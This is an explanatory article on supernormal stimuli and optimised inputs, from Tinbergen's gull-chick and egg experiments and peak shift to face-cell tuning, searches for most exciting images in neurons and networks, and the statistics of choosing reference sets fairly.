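# Inputs optimised to drive brains and neural networks beyond their natural range of response

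## Supernormal stimuli in animals, and the basic terms

An optimised input is an image, text or other stimulus that a search procedure has produced or selected to make a chosen response as strong as possible. The response can be the firing of a nerve cell, the activity of a region of the human brain, or a number computed inside an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers run such searches mainly to find out what a cell or a network component responds to. The searches also raise the more basic question of whether any input can draw a stronger response than any of the faces, landscapes, sentences or other inputs that the system would ordinarily meet. The system's natural range is the span of its responses to those ordinary inputs. Experimenters can only estimate this range from a reference set, the limited collection of natural inputs they test.

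By the middle of the twentieth century, animal behaviour researchers had found that some birds respond more vigorously to certain crude artificial objects than to good imitations of the real thing. They called these objects supernormal stimuli. A supernormal stimulus is an input that draws a stronger response than the natural inputs for which an animal evolved or learned that response.

### Gull chicks, beaks and rods

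An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower mandible. The newly hatched chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen wanted to know which features of the parent set off the pecking. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that an innate reaction depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. He said the way to find them was to compare two models that differ in a single feature. He cited an early test by Friedrich Goethe, who offered two chicks a pair of stuffed gull heads. The chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the natural red patch and 26 times at the one whose patch Goethe had painted yellow. Chicks also pecked at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

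Tinbergen's experiment on the patch used cardboard heads with yellow beaks and patches of various colours and positions. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to correct for it. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the models, and red again did not come first when they showed it more often than the rest. When they showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen had described doing but never did, red came first and the other models stayed in the same order.

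The preference for red held up, though the experiment that properly supports it dates from 2009. Carel ten Cate also wrote an essay comparing Tinbergen's successive publications with the earliest data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reprints its abstract. Tinbergen's later accounts differed more and more from those data, both on when and how he had done the experiment and on its results. In the replication, the extra showings had reduced the chicks' interest in the red model in particular. Any search that repeatedly presents its leading candidate risks underrating it in the same way.

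The supernormal stimulus came from other work, which is not affected by the problem with patch colours. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked unusually often at models with a long, narrow bill. The chicks responded most strongly to a thin red rod that tapered to a point and had three white bands near the end, though it hardly resembled a gull. Ross-Smith (2009) points out in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* that Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically.

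Ross-Smith looked for the effect in a close relative, the lesser black-backed gull, on Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. The chicks in the main tests hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. In one experiment, Ross-Smith showed 31 of these chicks the striped rod, a flat card model of an adult head in profile, and a card model of the bill as a chick sees it from below, in random order. The rod drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds and the head in profile drew 17.1. With another 22 chicks, the gap was much wider, at 20.9 against 10.4. In a third experiment, also with 22 chicks, the figures were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

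The response to the rod barely changed across the three experiments, while the response to the same design of card head doubled between the second and the third. Ross-Smith suggests that the other objects in the third experiment affected the result. Every object except the card head had at least three of the rod's four distinctive features (length, thinness, red colour and stripes), and a run of such attractive objects may have raised the chicks' pecking in general until it was close to its maximum. If so, the size of a supernormal effect depends on the conditions under which the experimenter measures the ordinary response. The ordinary stimulus was also an imitation. Ross-Smith gave the card head dimensions within the range of wild gulls, but these counts do not show that chicks would peck more at a rod than at a living parent that moves and calls.

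In the second experiment, Ross-Smith added the rod's features one at a time to the card head and counted the extra pecks per 30 seconds. Three white stripes over the red spot added 6.7 pecks, a red bill 3.5, a bill of double length 0.6 and a thin bill 0.1. These gains total about 11, close to the 10.5 extra pecks drawn by the rod, which has all four features. Tinbergen's 1948 paper calls this pattern heterogeneous summation, meaning that different features contribute separately to one response and their contributions roughly add. Where this holds, an experimenter can strengthen the response by combining features that no parent has together. The white stripes, which had the largest effect, are absent from the bills of all large white-headed gulls, the group to which both species belong.

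Removing one feature at a time gave less consistent results. A model with every feature except the stripes drew 14.1 pecks, fewer than the plain card head in the same experiment, but one lacking only thinness drew 22.3 and did as well as the rod. Exaggeration also increased pecking only up to a point. Ross-Smith painted knitting needles of seven thicknesses and offered them to 54 chicks. The rate rose from 13.3 pecks at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at 3 and at 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12.

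Why chicks should have such a preference is less clear. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill from below, the angle from which a crouching hatchling might first see it. The card model of that view drew 16.2 pecks, slightly fewer than the head in profile, which gives their idea little support. Ross-Smith leans towards food, since the worms that parents bring to young chicks are thin, reddish and segmented, but could not rule out an accident of the chick's nervous system. (Animals that have learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one can show a similar displacement, known as peak shift.)

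Ross-Smith cites earlier reports of supernormal pecking in the chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls. Adults of these species have no red spot on the bill, which is a further difficulty for Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation. Arctic terns show a milder version of the effect. Adults have plain red bills in the breeding season and black-tipped bills in winter. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a black-tipped bill than at a plain red one, the parents' breeding-season colour.

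### Oversized eggs

The other famous demonstrations concern incubation. Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct* made the oystercatcher a standard example. When offered a giant egg beside one of normal size, the bird tries to sit on the giant one. Ross-Smith lists greylag geese, pied flycatchers and herring gulls among the other birds that respond supernormally to the size or colour of eggs.

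The longest study by far was of the herring gull. Tinbergen's group in Leiden began it in the 1930s, and his pupil Gerard Baerends continued it in Groningen with Rudolf Drent, over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. They offered the birds pairs of artificial eggs and recorded which one they chose, to isolate the cues by which a gull recognises an egg (Ruwet 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*). According to the University of Groningen, Baerends made about two hundred dummies, including glass, square and giant eggs, and took them to a colony on the island of Terschelling. Size and shape governed the birds' behaviour. No gull would retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest, and square eggs did badly. Tarman (2017), in *Nikolaas Tinbergen*, reports that the gulls preferred large eggs to small ones and rounded eggs to angular ones, and that they preferred a large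 wooden egg even to a real one.

The two accounts differ on markings. Tarman says gulls prefer speckled eggs to plain ones, while according to the university's account the birds care little about spots or colour. Both may be fair summaries of a weak preference. A choice test can detect such a preference, but it only ranks two objects and doesn't measure how strongly the bird responds to either. Tinbergen also objected in 1948 that an animal in such a test often reacts to whichever dummy it happens to see first, so the effect of position can be mistaken for preference unless the experimenter takes great care. He generally favoured showing the models one after another, with rests between.

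In his own egg tests with H. L. Booy, blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally good at inducing a gull to sit, but a red egg of the right shape made the bird alternate between starting to settle and pecking hard at the egg. The egg's shape triggered the settling, and its colour triggered the pecking. A stimulus is therefore strong or weak only with respect to a particular response, so "supernormal" has a definite meaning only once the experimenter has specified that response.

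### From behaviour to neurons and networks

Experimenters designed all these stimuli by hand, mostly varying one feature at a time, and they could test only features they had thought of, such as white stripes. Even a small grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values that can vary independently, which is far too many for this method. The strongest stimulus may also depend on a combination that nobody would think of.

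These experiments all measured behaviour. A chick's pecking depends on its hunger, age, fatigue and motor skill as well as on what it sees, and an animal may sense a stimulus without responding to it. Nestling thrushes, for example, gape for food at a moving object above eye level, but when Tinbergen lowered the same object, they looked at it without gaping. To find out what happens between the eye and the beak, an experimenter has to measure activity inside the nervous system, and describing those measurements requires some terms.

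A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike lasts about a millisecond, and all the spikes from a given cell are about the same size, so experimenters usually count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time period, so 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds is a rate of 60 spikes per second. The count usually varies when the same image is shown again, so experimenters average over repeated presentations. They often also subtract the rate at which the cell fires without a stimulus. A neuron needs a short recovery period after each spike, which puts an upper limit on its firing rate.

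The receptive field of a visual neuron is the part of the visual field in which a change of light changes the cell's firing. An image wholly outside it normally draws no response. Inside it, the response depends on the pattern. A cell at an early stage of the visual cortex may fire for an edge at one angle but not at another, while cells at later stages have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex things, such as hands or faces. A neuron's "preferred" stimulus is only the one that drew the strongest response among those tested.

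In an artificial network the counterpart of a firing rate is an activation, the number that a unit computes for a given input. The simplest unit is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ that training has set, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

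A common choice for *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. "Unit" can also mean a channel, which is a set of artificial neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image, or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers treat as one quantity. Activations differ from firing rates in two ways that matter for a search. In principle, the same input always gives the same activation, so there is no noise to average away. Activations also have no fixed ceiling with this choice of *f*, so an activation far above what ordinary images produce is much easier to reach than a comparable firing rate in a living cell.

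An encoding model links the two kinds of system by predicting how a neuron or brain region will respond to a new input. Researchers build one by recording responses to many images and fitting a function to the pairs. Typically, an existing image network turns each image *x* into a list of features φ(*x*), and the fitting procedure finds the weights *w* and offset *b* for which the prediction *w*·φ(*x*) + *b* comes closest to the recorded responses. The researchers then test the model on images they left out of the fitting. A computer can use the model to calculate predicted responses to millions of images that no animal has ever seen, whereas a measured response comes from the real system. This difference matters most for the inputs that a search turns up. A model fitted to natural images has no data on how the neuron behaves far outside them, so a very high prediction for a strange image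 may reflect an error in the model, which only a recording can check.

Most recordings from single neurons require electrodes in the brain, which largely limits them to animals and patients undergoing surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works from outside the head, but it measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, the blood supply to the patch increases by more than the tissue needs, which raises the share of oxygen-rich blood there. The scanner can detect this change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. The signal lags behind the neural activity, peaking roughly five seconds after a brief stimulus. Researchers usually report it as a percentage change from a baseline in each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.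 An fMRI response can therefore be unusually large without any single cell exceeding its natural range, for instance because more cells than usual are active at once.

A computer can search in three main ways for inputs that produce a strong measured or predicted response. If the target is an artificial network or an encoding model whose internal weights are available, a program can follow the gradient by calculating how small changes to the input would alter the response, then changing the input step by step to raise it. If only the responses are available, as when researchers evolve images for neurons in a monkey's brain, the program can show a batch of inputs, recombine and alter those that drew the strongest responses, and repeat the process with the new inputs. The program can also measure or predict the response to every item in a large collection of existing images or sentences and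 select the items with the highest responses.

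## Why a response can peak outside the natural range

Training can give other animals a preference like the gull chick's for a striped rod. In 1959 H. M. Hanson published an experiment in which pigeons earned food by pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. For some groups, the disc sometimes showed a longer wavelength (555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group), and pecking at it then earned nothing. Hanson then showed the pigeons a range of wavelengths and counted their pecks. Birds that had seen only the rewarded light pecked most at 550. Those that had learned to tell it from 555 pecked most at about 540, a light that had never earned them food.

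This is peak shift, in which the preferred light lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist replot Hanson's curves and point out that the peak moved further when the two training lights were closer together.

### Overlapping gradients

Kenneth Spence had already published a theory in 1937 that predicts the shift. Reward builds up excitation, a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded wavelength, and lack of reward builds up inhibition, a tendency to hold back that is strongest at the unrewarded wavelength. Both fall away on either side of their peaks, and the animal's response is excitation minus inhibition. At 550 nanometres the excitation curve is at its peak and therefore flat, while the inhibition curve is still rising towards the unrewarded wavelength. A slightly shorter wavelength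 therefore produces almost as much excitation but less inhibition, so the response increases. If the unrewarded wavelength is far away, the inhibition curve is nearly flat at 550 too, and the peak response hardly moves.

Spence had to assume that the curves were bell-shaped, which isn't always true. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite an experiment in which rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, or the other way round. In both cases, the rats' responding rose steadily from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, and two bell curves cannot produce a line that keeps rising.

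Ghirlanda and Enquist propose a rule that covers both cases. They describe a stimulus *s* by the activity it causes in each receptor cell of the eye or ear, and measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activities cell by cell and adding up the products. With *s*⁺ for the rewarded stimulus and *s*⁻ for the unrewarded one, the animal should respond most to the stimulus with the highest value of

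*D*(*s*) = *s*·*s*⁺ − *s*·*s*⁻ = *s*·(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of an artificial neuron whose weights are the difference between the two training stimuli. Exaggerating that difference therefore raises *D*, so the rewarded stimulus generally doesn't give the highest value. When only the loudness of a sound changes, *D* keeps rising past the rewarded level until the receptors reach their limits. Changing the wavelength of a light makes some receptors more active and others less active while the total stays about the same, so *D* rises a little beyond the rewarded wavelength and then falls, as in Hanson's pigeons.

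The rule also identifies cases in which no stimulus should work better than the rewarded one. In another experiment, pigeons learned to peck during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence. Silence overlaps equally little with every tone, so only overlap with the rewarded tone matters, and no tone of the same intensity can overlap with it more than the rewarded tone itself does. As the rule predicts, experiments find that the peak moves only when the animal has had to distinguish the rewarded stimulus from something similar.

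Ghirlanda and Enquist admit that the rule fails for some stimuli, such as tilted lines. It also ranks stimuli without predicting how much stronger the best response will be. Their 2003 review of tests on animals from insects to humans, *A century of generalization*, found that the peak is considerably higher than the response to the familiar stimulus when intensity changes, but not much higher when a change only rearranges the stimulation, as with wavelength. Even with wavelength, the difference can be substantial. An abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* describes pigeons that had come to peck at a coloured light because food followed it. They pecked 33 to 80 per cent faster at their peak wavelength than at the training one.

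The effect is not always so clear. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) reports a weak peak shift in bumblebees, but the bees visited the shifted colour only about as often as the rewarded one. Livesey and McLaren (2009) report that in most experiments with people and simple stimuli, accuracy keeps rising to the ends of the range tested. Someone who had worked out a rule such as "choose the greener one" would produce this pattern.

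The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. On this view, a herring gull prefers an oddly coloured egg because it differs more from the surrounding nest than a normal egg does. Zebra finches show a similar effect in normal development. They learn to recognise the sexes from their parents, and males come to prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

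### Enquist and Arak's networks

If the bias follows from telling similar things apart, artificial networks should acquire it too. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) argued that such biases are inevitable in any mechanism that recognises signals, and that they may be enough to explain why males evolve ornaments such as extravagant tails. Each of their networks had a retina of 6 by 6 cells, ten intermediate units and one output unit. They trained the networks to accept a crude image of a long-tailed bird, representing a male of the female's own species, and to reject a short-tailed one. The trained networks responded even more strongly to a tail longer than any in the training images.

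Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa built the same network and did not get this result. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes the procedure in full. The group began with 20 networks with random weights. In each generation they tested every network on 50 images of the correct male in varying positions and orientations, 50 of the wrong male and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the correct male and lost one for accepting anything else. The group then made two copies of each of the ten best networks, with small random changes to some weights. After 10,000 generations the networks accepted the correct tail, two squares long, 98.1 per cent of the time and the one-square tail 2.6 per cent of the time. They accepted a three-square tail often, but less often than the correct one. Tests with tails of fractional length confirmed that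 acceptance peaked at two squares.

Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak stopped training too early, selected the networks less strictly or used unsuitable random patterns, which their short paper did not describe in detail. None of Kamo's variations produced a convincing supernormal response. The measure could have hidden a small one, because an acceptance rate of 98.1 per cent has almost no room to rise, but this ceiling does not explain why the networks accepted longer tails less often. In another model in the same thesis, signals became more exaggerated when each generation of networks had to learn them afresh in a limited time than when networks inherited their weights.

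Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected more broadly that these models are too simple to support the conclusions drawn from them about animals. Kamo's failure to reproduce the result is stronger evidence against calling it "inevitable". Training determines a network's response only to the training examples and to inputs that resemble them. Its response to other inputs depends on how long it was trained and which counterexamples were used, so an experimenter has to test for a supernormal response in each system.

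### Face cells and caricatures

Brain recordings show that many neurons respond most strongly at or beyond the edge of what an animal normally sees. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) studied the middle face patch, a small region in which almost every cell responds much more to faces than to other objects. They showed three macaques a cartoon face with 19 adjustable features, such as the width of the face, the distance between the eyes and the size of the irises. Each feature had 11 settings and changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Of the 272 cells recorded, 90 per cent responded to at least one feature, and those cells responded to about three on average.

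Of the significant tuning curves (graphs of firing rate against one feature), 62 per cent peaked at one end of the range. Two thirds of these had their lowest point at the opposite end, and on average they were almost straight lines. The ends of the range went beyond real faces, with eyes that almost merged or touched the sides of the face, and some faces longer or wider than those of any living primate. Adding a cell's separate responses to two features predicted its response to the pair almost as well as multiplying them, so a face that exaggerates several preferred features at once should produce a stronger response than one that exaggerates a single feature.

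These curves show that exaggeration strengthens a cell's response to a cartoon. An exaggerated cartoon may still excite the cell less than some real faces do, because the response to ordinary cartoons averaged only 83 per cent of the response to photographs. More direct evidence comes from cells farther forward in the temporal lobe, which other experimenters tested with realistic human faces. Many of these cells respond least to an average face. Their firing rises almost linearly as the image moves from the average face to a particular person's, and on to a caricature that exaggerates that person's distinctive features by 60 per cent.

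In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao put this pattern into a general form. They described each face by 50 numbers, some for its shape and the rest for its colouring and texture. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that they showed 2,000 such faces to two macaques and recorded from 205 cells. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) gives the relation they found as

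*r* = *c*·*f* + *c*₀

where *r* is the cell's response, *f* is the list of numbers describing the face, *c* is a list of weights and *c*₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis. Moving a face along this axis changes the firing steadily, and changing it in any direction at right angles to the axis has no effect. If the straight line continued for ever, the cell would have no best face at all, only a best direction.

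Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute the claim that this work "cracked the code" for recognising individuals, partly because researchers had known for decades that face cells vary their firing from one face to another. Their objection concerns recognition and does not challenge the steady rise in firing. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) raises a more relevant complication, because it found that a face cell uses different axes for faces and for other objects. In response to a face, the cell starts with the axis it uses for objects and switches to another about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. The best image for the cell's first spikes may therefore not be the best for its later ones.

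Neurons other than face cells also have such axes. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, whose responses increase gradually and roughly linearly from their least to their most effective images. In people, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) found axis coding in 41 per cent of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and 44 per cent in the right.

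### An illustration: the best input for a linear unit

A simple calculation shows how far the best input can lie above the best one in a reference set. It is an illustration and not a model of any real neuron. Take a unit whose response to an input *x* is the weighted sum *w*·*x*. Suppose that every input has the same length *R* (for an image, roughly the same overall contrast) and that the inputs are spread evenly over all directions in *d* dimensions. The response is then

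*w*·*x* = |*w*| *R* cos θ

where |*w*| is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the input and the weights. The response is strongest when the input points in exactly the same direction as the weights, which makes cos θ equal to 1.

For an input drawn at random, cos θ is zero on average. Its square averages 1/*d*, because the squares of the *d* coordinates of any direction add up to 1 and all coordinates have the same average. A typical value of cos θ is therefore about 1/√*d*, so with 100 dimensions a typical input comes within only about a tenth of zero, on a scale where the optimum is 1. When *d* is large, the values of cos θ follow something close to a bell curve, and the largest of *N* values drawn from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. This gives

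best of *N* inputs ÷ optimum ≈ √(2 ln *N* / *d*)

With *d* = 100 and *N* = 640, a number of images that an experimenter could show to a neuron, the ratio is 0.36, so the optimum is about 2.8 times the best response in the set. With 1.4 million inputs, some 2,200 times as many, the ratio is 0.53 and the optimum is still 1.9 times the best response. A program that knows the weights can instead construct the optimal input at once.

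The formula somewhat overstates the expected maximum of a random set, so it understates the gap. A more exact calculation gives about 3.3 and 2.1 instead of 2.8 and 1.9. The formula also fails in low dimensions. With *d* = 10, the best of 640 inputs reaches roughly four fifths of the optimum, but the formula gives a ratio above 1, which is impossible.

Most of the assumptions do not hold for real images. Real images are not spread evenly, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and edges and smooth surfaces are common. Evolution or training has also fitted the system's weights to such images, so the best natural images are closer to the optimum than random inputs would be. The gap between the best natural image and the optimum is wider when the weights point in a direction along which natural images hardly vary. Photographs also differ in contrast, and a high-contrast one can draw a strong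 response without having a better pattern, so a fair comparison must keep contrast equal. Each pixel has a darkest and a brightest possible value, and the ideal pattern may require values outside those limits. Many images in a large collection also resemble one another, so a million photographs are equivalent to fewer than a million independent draws.

### What limits the gain

A real neuron's response cannot keep rising linearly, because it levels off as the neuron nears its maximum firing rate. If the best natural image already drives a cell at 80 per cent of its maximum rate, no other image can increase the response by more than a quarter. Saturation shrinks the optimal input's advantage and can leave many inputs tied, although it doesn't lower the response to the optimal input. Freiwald and colleagues found that a cell often fired at its maximum rate for several incomplete cartoon faces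 as well as for a whole one.

Inhibition also keeps the responses to an image's parts from simply adding up. Freiwald and colleagues showed the seven parts of a cartoon face separately and found that the response to the whole face averaged only 42 per cent of the summed responses to the parts. Some parts suppressed firing. One cell responded to the outline, eyes and irises but fired less when hair was present. For such a cell, a search can find a stronger response than an intact face produces by removing the hair.

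However, a search cannot discard everything except a cell's preferred feature. On average, changing that feature had 2.2 times as much effect in a whole face as it did on its own, and 14 of 49 cells stopped responding to the feature when it appeared alone. Exaggeration may also push an image out of the category that a brain region responds to. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023) reports that extreme caricatures engage parts of the human brain that specialise in objects. It also cites scalp recordings in which caricatures strengthened some face-related signals and weakened another.

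The gain is also small where natural inputs already lie near the peak. The other 38 per cent of the tuning curves in the middle face patch peaked inside the tested range, so exaggerating those features past the peak reduces the response. The gain is probably small too for a cell in early visual cortex that responds to an edge at one angle, because ordinary scenes contain plenty of edges at every angle and a search has few other features to adjust.

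## Setting the natural range that an optimised input must beat

Whether an input has driven a system beyond its natural range depends as much on the natural inputs it is compared with as on the search that produced it. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used the goldfish output unit of CaffeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to test a program that evolves images. The unit's highest activation was 30.67 across 10,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and 40.55 across all 1.4 million photographs in the collection. An evolved image reached 72.42, which is 2.4 times the highest activation in the random sample but only 1.8 times the highest in the full collection.

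### Which inputs count as natural, and how many

The highest activation in a random sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, which was about 4.6 for the goldfish unit. At this rate, a collection would need some ten million times as many photographs as ImageNet before one of them activated the unit as strongly as the evolved image did, though this is only a rough extrapolation from two points.

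The variety of the natural images matters as well as their number. For units in later layers, Xiao and Kreiman found lower maximum responses when they sampled from only ten ImageNet categories than when they took the same number of photographs from the whole collection. Two thousand pictures of faces, tools and houses may be enough to estimate a face cell's natural maximum but nearly useless for a cell that prefers trees.

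The obvious reference set for an artificial network is its training data. ImageNet includes the photographs used to train CaffeNet, so the goldfish unit's reference set contained the goldfish photographs it had learned from. No such record exists of what an animal has seen. A laboratory monkey has seen its keepers far more often than the cars and beaches in a public collection. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes one site in a monkey's brain that responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar keeper in mask and gown than to the images evolved for it. Without those photographs in the reference set, the evolved images would probably have seemed to beat the natural range.

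In the primary visual cortex (V1), the same group used gratings, which are striped patterns, as the reference images. A stronger response to an evolved image than to any grating shows that the search worked, but it doesn't show that the response exceeds the natural range, because a grating is hardly more natural than an evolved image. Computer-rendered scenes are an intermediate case. They let an experimenter control the size, position and lighting of every object, but they lack much of the detail in a photograph and may combine objects and backgrounds that no animal would see together. Sentences raise similar problems. A set taken from newspapers leaves out conversation, and an odd sentence that somebody wrote is still natural, even if it looks like the product of a search.

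### Maximum, percentile or mean

The experimenter also has to choose which value the optimised input must exceed. The mean is the easiest to beat, because a selective neuron responds weakly to most images, so any photograph it favours will produce a response far above average. Beating the mean shows that an input produces a stronger response than a typical one, but many natural inputs do too. The sentence experiments discussed later use a mean.

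A high percentile is a stricter threshold. The 99th percentile is the response that 99% of reference inputs do not exceed. Adding more images of the same kind hardly changes it, and a single outlying measurement cannot set it. But 1% of natural inputs still produce a stronger response, which for ImageNet means about 14,000 photographs.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues used an encoding model to design a most exciting input (MEI), the image predicted to drive a neuron hardest, for each of 150 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse. They then calculated the predicted responses to patches from 5,000 photographs. On average, 1.6 per cent of the patches produced more than half the predicted response to the MEI, and 0.04 per cent produced more than three quarters. An image half as effective as the MEI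 would therefore exceed the 98th percentile of the natural patches, but about 80 of the 5,000 would still drive the neuron harder.

The claim that an input is beyond the natural range requires a comparison with the strongest response to any reference input. This maximum depends on the size of the reference set and on the measured response to a single input, so a study should report how many reference inputs it used and how many times it showed the best one.

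### Contrast, brightness, size and position

A search that is free to raise contrast may win for that reason alone. The usual measure is root-mean-square contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values *x*ᵢ around their mean *μ*:

*c* = √[(1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)²]

To give every image the same mean brightness *μ*₀ and contrast *c*₀, the experimenter replaces each pixel value with

*μ*₀ + (*c*₀/*c*)(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)

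Some of the new values may be darker than the screen's black or brighter than its white. Cutting them off at those limits changes the contrast again, so the finished images are worth measuring.

The comparison also depends on the area over which the experimenter matches contrast. An MEI for a mouse neuron is a small pattern on a grey background, whereas a photograph fills the screen. If the two have equal contrast over the whole screen, the MEI has nearly all of its contrast inside the neuron's receptive field and the photograph has only a fraction there. To deal with this, Walker and Sinz drew a mask around each MEI and shrank it until the model's response to the masked MEI fell below 90 per cent of its response to the whole MEI. They cut every photograph to the same shape, matched the brightness and contrast of the resulting patches, and showed the mouse the patch with the highest predicted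 response for each neuron. They took only one patch from each photograph, at a fixed position. Trying other positions would have given them many more natural patches to choose from without any extra recording.

They also showed the whole photographs from which the winning patches came. This matters because animals normally see whole scenes, and what surrounds a neuron's receptive field can weaken or strengthen its response. But the photograph containing the best patch may not be the one that drives the neuron most when shown whole, so this comparison may have favoured the MEI.

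An experimenter could also match colour, sharpness and the amount of fine detail, but matching more and more properties would eventually remove the differences that the search found. Which properties to match depends on the claim. To show that a neuron prefers a particular pattern, an experimenter has to match contrast and brightness. The experimenter can leave them unmatched if the claim is only that no natural image drives the neuron as hard, provided that the reference set includes bright, high-contrast photographs. For text, the corresponding properties include length and how common the words are.

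### Why the best of many measurements looks too good

Suppose that 640 images all evoke the same true response from a neuron, 60 spikes per second, and that single measurements scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 15. This much noise is realistic, because a neuron's spike count often varies by about the square root of its mean, which for 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds is 3.5 spikes, or 17 spikes per second. The experimenter shows each image once and picks the one with the highest measured response.

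The largest of 640 values from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The "best" image therefore appears to evoke 60 + 3.1 × 15, or about 107 spikes per second. It is no better than the other 639, and if the experimenter shows it again, it will evoke 60 on average. Each measurement is the sum of a true response and some luck, so picking the highest one favours lucky measurements, an effect called selection bias.

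In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define "double dipping" as using the same data for both selection and measurement. They tested how well a program could tell from fMRI recordings which task a person was doing and what kind of object the person was viewing. They first used all the data to select the voxels that differed between conditions, then split the data into halves for training and testing the program. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both task and object, where guessing would give 50. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers, so splitting the data after the selection had not removed the bias. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the object.

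Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this error in at least one analysis in 57 of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and could not rule it out in another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

Repeating each measurement reduces the bias but does not remove it. Averaging ten presentations of each of the 640 images lowers the standard deviation to 15/√10, or 4.7, but the winner still appears to evoke 75 spikes per second instead of its true 60. Split-half scoring removes the bias using the same ten trials. The experimenter chooses the winner from the five odd-numbered trials, where it appears to evoke about 81, and then reports its average over the five even-numbered trials. The noise in the even-numbered trials did not affect the choice, so the expected score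 is 60.

Real images also differ in the responses they truly evoke. Suppose these true responses have a mean of 60 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 640 images then truly evokes about 91. The image with the highest average on the odd-numbered trials appears to evoke 97 but averages only about 86 on the even-numbered trials, because it is often a lucky image rather than the best one. Split-half scoring gives a fair estimate for the chosen image but underestimates the maximum of the set. If that set is the reference set, the underestimate makes the natural range easier for the optimised input to beat. A good remedy is to show the ten or twenty strongest natural images from a first pass many more times, mixed with the optimised input.

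Sets of unequal size add to the problem by favouring the larger set. With the same noise and no true differences, the highest of 40 single measurements would be about 92 spikes per second and the highest of 640 about 107. Comparing 640 optimised images with 40 photographs would therefore show an advantage of about 14 spikes per second for the optimised images where none existed.

Ponce and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by showing equal numbers of evolved and reference images in every round of their search. They then compared the highest single-trial responses in the two groups, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the trials. Resampling shows how much a maximum might vary, but it doesn't correct for the chance variation that inflates a maximum. The inflation isn't quite equal in the two groups either, because late in a successful search almost every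 evolved image evokes a strong response, while only a few reference images do. The evolved images therefore have many more chances of an exceptionally high trial.

Two days after one of the searches, the group ran a stricter test, showing the same neuron 2,550 natural images and the best evolved image from each round, with 10 to 12 repeats of each. Because these trials were new, chance high responses during the search could not inflate the evolved images' scores. Any remaining bias probably favoured the natural images, since there were about twelve times as many of them and so more chances for one to get a high average by luck.

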